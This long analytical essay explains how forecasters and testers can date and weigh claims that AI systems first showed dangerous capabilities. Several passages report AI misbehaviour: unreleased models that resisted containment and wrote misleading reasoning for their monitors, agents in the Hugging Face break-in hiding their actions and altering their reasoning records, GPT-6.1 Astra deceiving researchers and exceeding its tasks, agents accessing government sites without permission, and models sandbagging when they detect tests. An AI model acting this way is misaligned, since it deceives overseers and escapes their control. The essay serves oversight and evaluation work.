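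The dates in the GPT-2 case are unusually clear. OpenAI announced the capability nine months before the public could use the full model, so nobody who relied on the announcement would have dated the capability too late, though they would have misjudged how dangerous it was.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

By 2026, unannounced capabilities were the more serious problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for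 the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the companies could solve these problems, but others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The clearest public evidence that outsiders can check is mathematical. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so these results establish that unreleased models were extremely good at mathematics by the time the proofs appeared. They don't show how good the same models are at breaking into computers, or how many attempts at a proof failed.

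The rest of the story depends on its two dozen employee sources, a large number for a story of this kind. In the replies that Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that they have stronger internal models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". But the sources were anonymous, and many may have been repeating what they had heard from the same few colleagues. The phrase "far more powerful" also comes without a task, score or date. The story is good evidence that public models lag behind internal ones, but it gives almost no indication of how far.

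Outside testers can't easily fill the gap. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of how well AI models do the kind of work involved in AI research. It covers only public models and warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A forecaster who uses it to describe the state of AI in November 2026 would leave out any models that developers hadn't released. The public learned about the models that broke into Hugging Face because the company reported the attack. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's test environment, outsiders might have learned nothing about them until much later.

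The delay can be short. According to OpenAI, it was training models of Astra's class by 20 July 2026. It announced its first concerns about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The public record therefore dates the capability to August at the latest. But OpenAI chose to publish those dates, and readers have no similar record for the models that Mills's sources described.

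Mills also reports that staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, release dates would stop being even a rough guide to when a capability appeared.

#### What published tests leave out

Some researchers think that companies' published tests also give a poor picture of the models they use internally. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September that companies often ran their best models internally with important safeguards off. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan suspected that this had contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one. He inferred from the incidents that the tests published before a release may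 not represent how companies use a model.

OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said the Claude models in its incidents ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Leaving safeguards off is reasonable in a capability test, but a company's staff, or anyone who stole the model, could then have a dangerous capability that ordinary customers never get. In that case, a safety report that describes only the released product will give the wrong date for when those people first had the capability.

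Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". If both are right, a company may publish everything its investigators found and still understate what its models did.

### The release OpenAI halted

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced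 models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

*The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would otherwise have announced it that day, or at all. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. News outlets disagreed about what the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay and Gangwar a cancellation, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said that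 OpenAI had chosen not to release the model.

The halt is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's researchers saw behaviour that worried them, because the company gave up the launch of an improved flagship model a few weeks before it was due. The timing of the story could still prompt some scepticism. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to speak at its annual developer conference. A story about restraint suited both occasions.

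OpenAI's statement about halting the rollout is weak evidence of what the model could do. It included no success rate and no comparison with GPT-6 Astra, and "more persistent" could describe a small change or a large one. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not explained publicly what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation". He also called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model but said that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

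Some records of progress also omit models whose release was halted. METR's chart plots models by release date, so it would not include GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI never released it. Readers would see the improvement only when a later model came out, and would date it to that model's release.

### A milestone that OpenAI graded itself

In October 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached this goal "according to our measurements". This counts as a claim about a dangerous capability because AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise. Anthropic has a threshold for this.

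OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because it doesn't specify what share of tasks the system must complete or how much direction a person may give. A system that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably qualify.

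Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its staff used AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. The second figure counts an agent's working time equally whether it succeeds or fails at a task. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

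OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but it used another AI system to judge the outcomes and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If agents succeeded at 40 tasks in 100, failed at 40, and had uncertain outcomes in the other 20, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

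OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (18 November 2026) gave more useful numbers. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

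A month after OpenAI declared that it had an AI intern capable of some tasks lasting days, its agents were failing more than half of the tasks lasting a few hours when nobody helped them. These failures show how little the September claim established. It allowed for human direction and set no success rate, so the failures don't contradict it.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Suppose there were only two kinds of task, monitoring and one other, with October's success rates of 79% and 25%. Agents would succeed at 41% of tasks overall if monitoring made up 30% of them, and at 57% if it made up 60%, without having improved at anything. OpenAI's September post did report that researchers were using agents notably more for monitoring. But they were also delegating longer and more difficult work, which would push the overall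 rate down. Some real improvement seems very likely, though the doubling may overstate or understate it.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that weakened its own headline. It also called its measurements preliminary and said the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that the September announcement came a day after OpenAI had acknowledged another incident of misbehaviour by its models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had at the same time called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. This combination can be read as candour or as an advertisement with a warning attached, but either way the task data are more informative than the title "research intern".

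### Reporting the best of several results

A company can inflate a score without inventing anything, by running several tests and publishing only the highest result. Suppose a model can correctly answer half of the questions in a very large collection, and its developer tests it on several sets of 100 questions drawn at random from that collection. The score will vary by chance from set to set, typically by about 5 percentage points either way (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05). If the developer treats 60% as the threshold for a dangerous capability and publishes only the highest score, the published score may reach the threshold even though the model can answer only half of the questions in the collection.

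| Sets tested | Average published score | Chance that at least one score reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 56% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 25% |
| 20 | 59% | 44% |

With twenty sets, the developer would have nearly an even chance of announcing a capability that the model doesn't have by the developer's own standard. Selective publication can also hide a capability. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could publish only the lowest of ten scores. For a model whose true score was 60%, the lowest score would average about 42%, so the model would usually appear safely below the threshold.

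The remedy is to publish every result, or at least to say how many there were. OpenAI's November post is a good example because it included the other figures along with the 79%, which would have looked more impressive alone.

### Scores for disclosure

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the data used in training to the effects of their models on society. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

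The fall of 17 points exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Wan and colleagues revised the questions for 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. A procedure new in 2024 had also raised that year's average by letting companies supply information they had never published. The scores of companies assessed in both years are more informative, though the revised questions affect them too.

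| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models feature in most of the recent first-appearance claims, fell by about 8 points on average. The decline was partly due to harder questions, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share.

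The index's findings about testing matter more than the total score for judging claims about dangerous capabilities. Companies usually publish test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model had already seen some of the answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from being very open. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more, although IBM faces different commercial pressures.

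Companies' safety promises are vaguer still. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Any of them could have scored 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The scores cover only what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

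It found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders often can't tell when a company should have acted. It also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without listing or explaining the changes, so outsiders can easily mistake a changed threshold for a changed model.

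## How a forecaster can turn a claim into a date and a probability

A forecaster who reads that an AI system has done something dangerous for the first time has to estimate when the capability arrived and how likely the claim is to be true. Simple arithmetic helps with both estimates, which the announcement date alone does not provide.

### Dating by interval

A capability arrived after the last adequate negative test and no later than the first confirmed positive result. A positive result counts as confirmed if someone other than the announcer has reproduced it, or if anyone can check the evidence.

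Both ends of the interval depend on when the models existed, not on when somebody tested them. Suppose testers build a new cyber range in December, and the model that was the best in the world the previous spring fails it. The failure shows that the capability did not exist that spring. If a newer model passes, it could have passed on the day its training ended, given the same tools, so the latest possible date moves back to that day. Companies seldom publish that date, so forecasters often have to use the release date.

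AISI's results on The Last Ones suggest that AI models became able to take over this network between February and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed all ten attempts, and AISI announced in April that Mythos Preview had succeeded in three. But another company may have had a better model that AISI hadn't tested, and ten failures may be too few to show that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability.

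If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, it fails all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| True success rate | Chance of missing it in 10 runs | Chance of missing it in 30 runs | Runs needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost none | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 299 |

Ten runs are enough to rule out a model that succeeds half the time, but not one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

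*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, reports that Anthropic gave Claude 3 ten attempts at each task when testing whether it could operate and copy itself without help. One success counted as passing a task, and the limit was passing half the tasks. Using many tasks can make up for having few runs of each. On 20 unrelated tasks, a model with a 10% success rate on each would pass about 13 on average and reach the limit roughly 95% of the time. A tester with only one long task, such as a cyber range, can't make up for few runs this way.

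More runs don't help if the set-up is bad. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task in 10% of attempts. Ten failures and no successes should lower the chance that it has this capability to 26%, and 29 failures should lower it to under 5%. Now suppose there is also a 25% chance that a low token cap or a missing tool would have stopped even a capable model. Ten failures then leave a 34% chance that the model has the capability, 29 failures leave 22%, and even an unlimited number would leave 20%.

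A negative test is therefore adequate only if it used enough runs, good elicitation and the best model of its time. If the latest negative test doesn't meet these conditions, the forecaster should use an earlier, better one and accept a wider interval. The forecaster can then use the dating-error formula to estimate how long before the first positive test the capability probably appeared.

### Discounting with Bayes' rule

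Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a claim. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false. The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates of any company's reliability.

Suppose a company announces that its model is the first that can do some dangerous task. Before the announcement, the forecaster gave this a 30% chance. The company would make the announcement 90% of the time if the capability were new, and 30% of the time if it were not. The probability that the claim is true is now

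(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%.

An outside laboratory then repeats the work and gets the same result. Suppose this happens 80% of the time when such claims are true and 10% of the time when they are false, so the result is eight times as likely if the claim is true. The odds that the claim is true were 0.27:0.21, or about 1.3 to 1. Multiplying them by eight gives about 10.3 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the laboratory had failed to reproduce the result, the probability would have fallen from 56% to 22%.

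The answer depends heavily on what the company would have said if the capability were not new.

| Chance of the same announcement if the capability is not new | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the replication |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 98% |
| 30% | 56% | 91% |
| 60% | 39% | 84% |
| 90% | 30% | 77% |

In the last row, the company would have made the claim whether or not it was true, so the announcement is not evidence and the forecaster's probability stays at 30%. The replication is still evidence because it comes from someone else. A company that publishes its failures, tests older models alongside the new one and gives up something by making the claim belongs nearer the top of the table.

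Two mistakes can make the probability far too high. One is to count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who treated two news stories about one laboratory's test as two independent replications would raise the probability from 56% to 99%. The House committee's letter about Anthropic's espionage report, for instance, was not independent evidence. The other mistake is to accept a replication that tests only the new model, which shows that the model can do the task but not that it was the first. To support "first", the outside laboratory also has to give older models a fair attempt, as AISI did with one older model on Zero Energy.

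Past trends are a sensible source for the starting figure of 30%, but the fact that someone is asking the question can also be evidence. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Claude gave a 0.05% chance that AI would prove the hypothesis within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because AI had already proved it. A forecaster who raises the starting figure for this reason would count the same evidence twice by also updating on the announcement.

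### What happened to earlier claims

It would be better to take these percentages from experience. The cases described so far show the main ways a claim can turn out.

| Claim, as announced or widely understood | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026: Mythos Preview is the first model to take over The Last Ones | A later snapshot succeeded twice as often | Confirmed |
| Anthropic, 2026: Mythos Preview is far better at building exploits | Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of trend | Confirmed |
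| Anthropic, 2026: Mythos Preview is far better at finding flaws | Older and cheaper models were already good at it | Narrowed |
| University of Illinois, 2024: GPT-4 can exploit most known flaws it is given | Agents did much worse on a harder set | Narrowed |
| Fudan University, 2024: AI can replicate itself | Models struggled with the harder steps | Narrowed |
| OpenAI, 2019: GPT-2 may be too dangerous to release in full | Nine months of monitoring found little misuse | Narrowed |
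| Meta, 2024: models can barely exploit simple faulty programs | Google got a perfect score on one test from a model Meta had tested | Reversed |
| ESET, 2025: criminals have AI-powered ransomware (readers' inference) | A university team had written it | Reversed |
| Anthropic, 2026: its models' first break-in during tests was in April | Anthropic found one from January | Moved earlier |
| OpenAI, 2026: its agents' break-in behaviour appeared in July | OpenAI traced the behaviour back at least two months | Moved earlier |
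| Anthropic, 2025: AI did 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign | Only Anthropic can check the figure | Unsettled |
| News outlets, 2021: a drone in Libya attacked people by itself | Nobody has shown that it did | Unsettled |

Later evidence confirmed only two of the twelve claims, but 17% is not the rate at which such claims hold up, because the table was chosen to be instructive and disputed claims are usually more instructive than sound ones. Hardly anyone writes about a developer's reported score that turns out to be right. The count also depends on how the claims are divided, since Anthropic's April announcement would be a single "narrowed" case if exploits and flaws shared a row. Four of the twelve claims are Anthropic's, and several are so recent that better evidence has had little time to appear.

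To get a reliable base rate, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing how they turned out. They could list every first-appearance claim in a single year's system cards, government test reports and security firms' announcements, then sample them at random. They would need to record the exact wording, follow each claim for the same length of time, and use graders who don't know who made each claim. They should include statements that a capability is absent, which can also be wrong, and report unsettled cases separately. Even then the estimate would be rough, because if 30 of 50 claims held up, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 45% to 74%.

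The annual State of AI Report keeps a complete record of this kind for its own forecasts. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit. A study of first-appearance claims would have the same difficulty scoring narrowed claims, and would probably have more of them.

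### Wording a forecasting question

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree whether it came true. On forecasting sites, a question's author writes rules in advance for deciding this, and the answer can depend more on those rules than on the event itself.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that models still in development had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that this was enough for gold, though the medals were unofficial. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved to Yes. But *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to No, because it required a model that at least some outsiders could run. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* was a real-money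 market with about $1 million of trading, and its last recorded trades for Yes were at a tenth of a cent. Its rules began with whether "any AI" would get a gold medal, but then made the answer depend on two named prize organisations.

All three prices could have been sensible at the same time. It would have been wrong to cite the real-money market as evidence that AI had not reached gold-medal standard. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had clearer rules, which specified the set of problems, required a gold-medal score rather than an actual medal, held the AI to human time limits, and allowed a month for reliable publications to report the result.

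Questions about dangerous capabilities are harder to word because they usually depend on what a company says. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required Anthropic to make the claim "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the question's author was about to resolve it to Yes, but decided to wait after another user pointed out that Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. Only the words "without hedging" distinguished safeguards applied as a precaution from a finding that the model needed them.

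*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. A forecasting question should therefore resolve to Yes if it was about whether Anthropic would say it had met the threshold, but not if it was about whether Anthropic would say a model had met it.

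FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* estimates a 78% chance that Anthropic will either formally state that a model has crossed one of several thresholds or activate equivalent safeguards by that date. FutureSearch considers the safeguards route more likely, so the estimate is mostly a forecast of what Anthropic will do, not of whether a new dangerous capability will appear.

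Companies can also remove the category that a question depends on. A survey at the end of 2024 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, so the question had no answer.

A forecast also needs a rule for which date counts. Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025) asks when the company will first report that a system has reached a certain level of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk. This is easy to resolve, but it forecasts the disclosure, which may come long after the capability. Only three people had answered, so its estimate of October 2027 meant little. *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* comes closer to dating the capability. After a company makes a qualifying disclosure, the question stays open for six months in case somebody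 reports that an older model had already reached the level. If so, the answer is the date that model's training ended.

A good question about a cyber capability might read: "By 31 December 2027, will a government institute report that an AI model took over a simulated company network, with human defenders responding, in at least 3 of 10 runs and with no human help after the first instruction?" The rules should exclude precautionary determinations, explain what happens if nobody runs such a test, and specify which date to record. Asking the same question about only publicly available models would show how far forecasters expect the public to lag behind the companies.

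### How forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Forecasts of when AI would pass particular tests have often been too late. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching Olympiad gold by July 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. On all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not clearly beat that rule.

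Forecasts about biological risk were also too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched that team.

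Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluated forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting fast progress. Their median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025 were close on some benchmarks and far off on others.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
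| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |

The hacking forecast had the largest error. Many participants expected companies not to report high scores because they would attract scrutiny, and lowering their forecasts to account for this made them less accurate.

The same group gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its chemical and biological risk level from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to participants underestimating how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first applied the high level to a model, ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, so participants may also have underestimated the company's caution.

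The biggest recent miss was in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. The forecast date on the forecasting site Metaculus had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and was about 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than that, though nowhere near 2026.

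Newer forecasts can become outdated within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in April and May 2026 about the longest software task, in human working time, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster wrote that their similar prediction from January already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

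Some forecasts have expected too much of AI. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed very fast progress. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reports that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had grown at only 0.66 times the pace on the scenario's original graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in the underlying model from the same month.

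These studies suggest moving forecasts of test results earlier, especially for work that computers can check. The case for this is much weaker for hands-on work, where results in the one good trial were well below expectations. Nobody has scored a large set of forecasts about dangerous capabilities alone, so forecasters have to judge how large the adjustment should be.

### Does discounting make forecasters slow?

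If most forecasts have been too late, a habit of doubting announcements could make that error worse. Forecasters who wait for replication may still be at 56% when the next model comes out.

But doubting that a capability is new is different from doubting that it exists. In the example above, the forecaster gave a 70% chance that the company's claim was false. Suppose this was made up of a 40% chance that an older model could already do the task and a 30% chance that no model could, and that the company would make its announcement 30% of the time in either case. After the announcement, the chance that this model was the first is 56%, the chance that an older one could do it is 25%, and the chance that no model can is 19%. The forecaster should therefore be 81% confident that the capability exists and put a good part of that on a date before the announcement, so doubting the word "first" can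 make a forecast earlier.

No one needs to reach 91% before acting. If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 10%. Some checks are fast. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the Riemann proof, 17 million lines of computer code, the day after its announcement. Few dangerous capabilities come with evidence that software can check, but a forecaster can at least raise the estimate as soon as a check confirms the claim.

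The objection is right about outdated priors. With a prior of 5% instead of 30%, the same announcement raises the probability only to 14%, and the same replication only to 56%. A forecaster who takes the prior from last year's trend will keep doubting true claims, however careful the rest of the calculation is. The best protection is to recalculate the trend whenever a major model comes out and to track how accurate past forecasts were.

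Forecasters can also overcorrect. In the days after the Riemann proof, real-money markets moved from a 5% chance to a more than 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but the jump was an overreaction.

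## How governments and outside testers can check a claim

Forecasters mostly rely on what companies choose to publish. Governments and outside testers can sometimes get more, such as an unreleased model or the logs of an attack. They can check a claim in several ways, using each to catch a different error.

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Test a version without safeguards | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
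| Run an older model on the same test | Calling a capability new when it isn't, or missing a fault that makes the test easy |
| Keep the test material unpublished | Crediting a model with answers it memorised in training |
| Fix the threshold, budget and number of runs in advance | Reporting the best of several results, or moving the threshold afterwards |
| Give investigators the logs | Blaming the wrong attacker, or exaggerating how much the AI did |
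| Have a second team repeat the work | Relying on a mistake in the first team's set-up |
| Report every setting that affects the result | Mistaking an old model or a poor set-up for the limit of what AI can do |

### How the checks work in practice

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for a version of a model without safeguards, because for most leading models nobody else can supply one. Even that version may show less than its full abilities in tests. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The *Singapore Consensus*, by Bengio and colleagues, therefore prioritises tests that still work when a model detects them and deliberately underperforms.

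Testers who use an older model as a control, as in AISI's Zero Energy test, need to give it the same tools, budget and number of runs as the new model. Otherwise, the older model's failure is weak evidence that the capability is new. Even then, a control can't reveal a fault in the test that only a stronger model can exploit.

Unpublished questions protect against memorised answers. Suppose a model solves 60% of the puzzles in a public collection but only 35% of newly written ones that people find equally hard. Much of the difference probably comes from public puzzles in its training data, and 35% is the better estimate of its ability. But outsiders can't inspect a private test for mistakes. The institute that runs the test can let a second institute examine it in confidence, and can publish it once a newer version has replaced it.

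Logs matter most for claims about attacks. An official who could read Anthropic's logs could check its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, without publishing anything useful to other attackers. An agency with logs from several companies could also look for earlier cases that no single company can see. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. Investigators also need to choose for themselves which period to examine, unlike in the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI chose the period.

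A second team that reuses the first team's software and tasks will reproduce any faults in them. But if it changes everything and gets a different result, nobody will know why. When Google's researchers repeated Meta's hacking tests, they avoided both problems by reproducing the original scores first and then changing the set-up. Such repeats are rare, even for prominent tests. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues noted that nobody had yet independently replicated AISI's results on The Last Ones.

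### Reporting standards

Reporting standards are easier to apply than the other checks because they don't require access to the model. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that companies release with their models. It covers what a test measures, how the company ran it, and how the result affected the company's decisions. Readers can then tell, for example, whether an "expert baseline" came from three people or thirty.

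VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist proposed by Gringras and Salahshoor, is for ordinary academic studies of what a named model can do. Their audit shows why a checklist might help. Only 2.2% of the abstracts about models with a reasoning mode stated whether the mode was on. Several small handicaps can also add up to a large one. If nine settings each independently reduce a model's performance by 5%, it will show only about 63% of what it can do (0.95^9). This is only an illustration, because real settings interact.

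Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and reviewers to enforce the checklist. They also want funders to require the same disclosure as a condition of grants and to provide access to models, since some researchers may use old ones because they can't afford better. Their online tool audits a paper when a user enters its identifier. They acknowledge that a checklist can't show whether a better model would have changed the result, and a test can be poor even if it is fully reported.

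### A common threshold for every company

Because each company writes its own thresholds, Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum ones that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the same figure without AI, added up over all types of attack.

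Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small firms, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model then lets the criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and raises their success rate to 8%, so the expected harm rises by $14 million to $24 million (1,500 × 0.08 × $200,000). The increase also depends on how the company releases the model. If selling it only to vetted customers reduced its effect on crime to a tenth, the extra harm would be $1.4 million.

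The formula can connect OpenAI's capability-based thresholds with Google's outcome-based one. To use it, though, somebody has to supply the numbers.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, including about $50 billion from phishing and other common crime. The estimate leaves out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. They chose many of the inputs by judgement and adjusted the figures for individual types of attack to add up to $500 billion.

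The exact result isn't reliable. But even if the starting figure were only $100 billion, the added harm would be nearly $14 billion, well above the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses to define a catastrophe. The comparison is loose, because California's figure is for a single incident and the $14 billion is a total for the year. By the central estimate, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with an openly sold model to keep the added harm below $1 billion. To verify that, an auditor would need to know such things as how often false identities pass the company's customer checks and how often users defeat its safeguards.

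The cyber threshold they propose would trigger extra safeguards once a model showed it could complete The Last Ones at all, using 100 million tokens per attempt, with the supporting software and number of runs fixed in advance. This threshold does not depend on the dollar estimate. In April 2026, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met it. OpenAI added safeguards because it judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the company's High level. Anthropic had no cyber threshold and limited access to Mythos Preview voluntarily.

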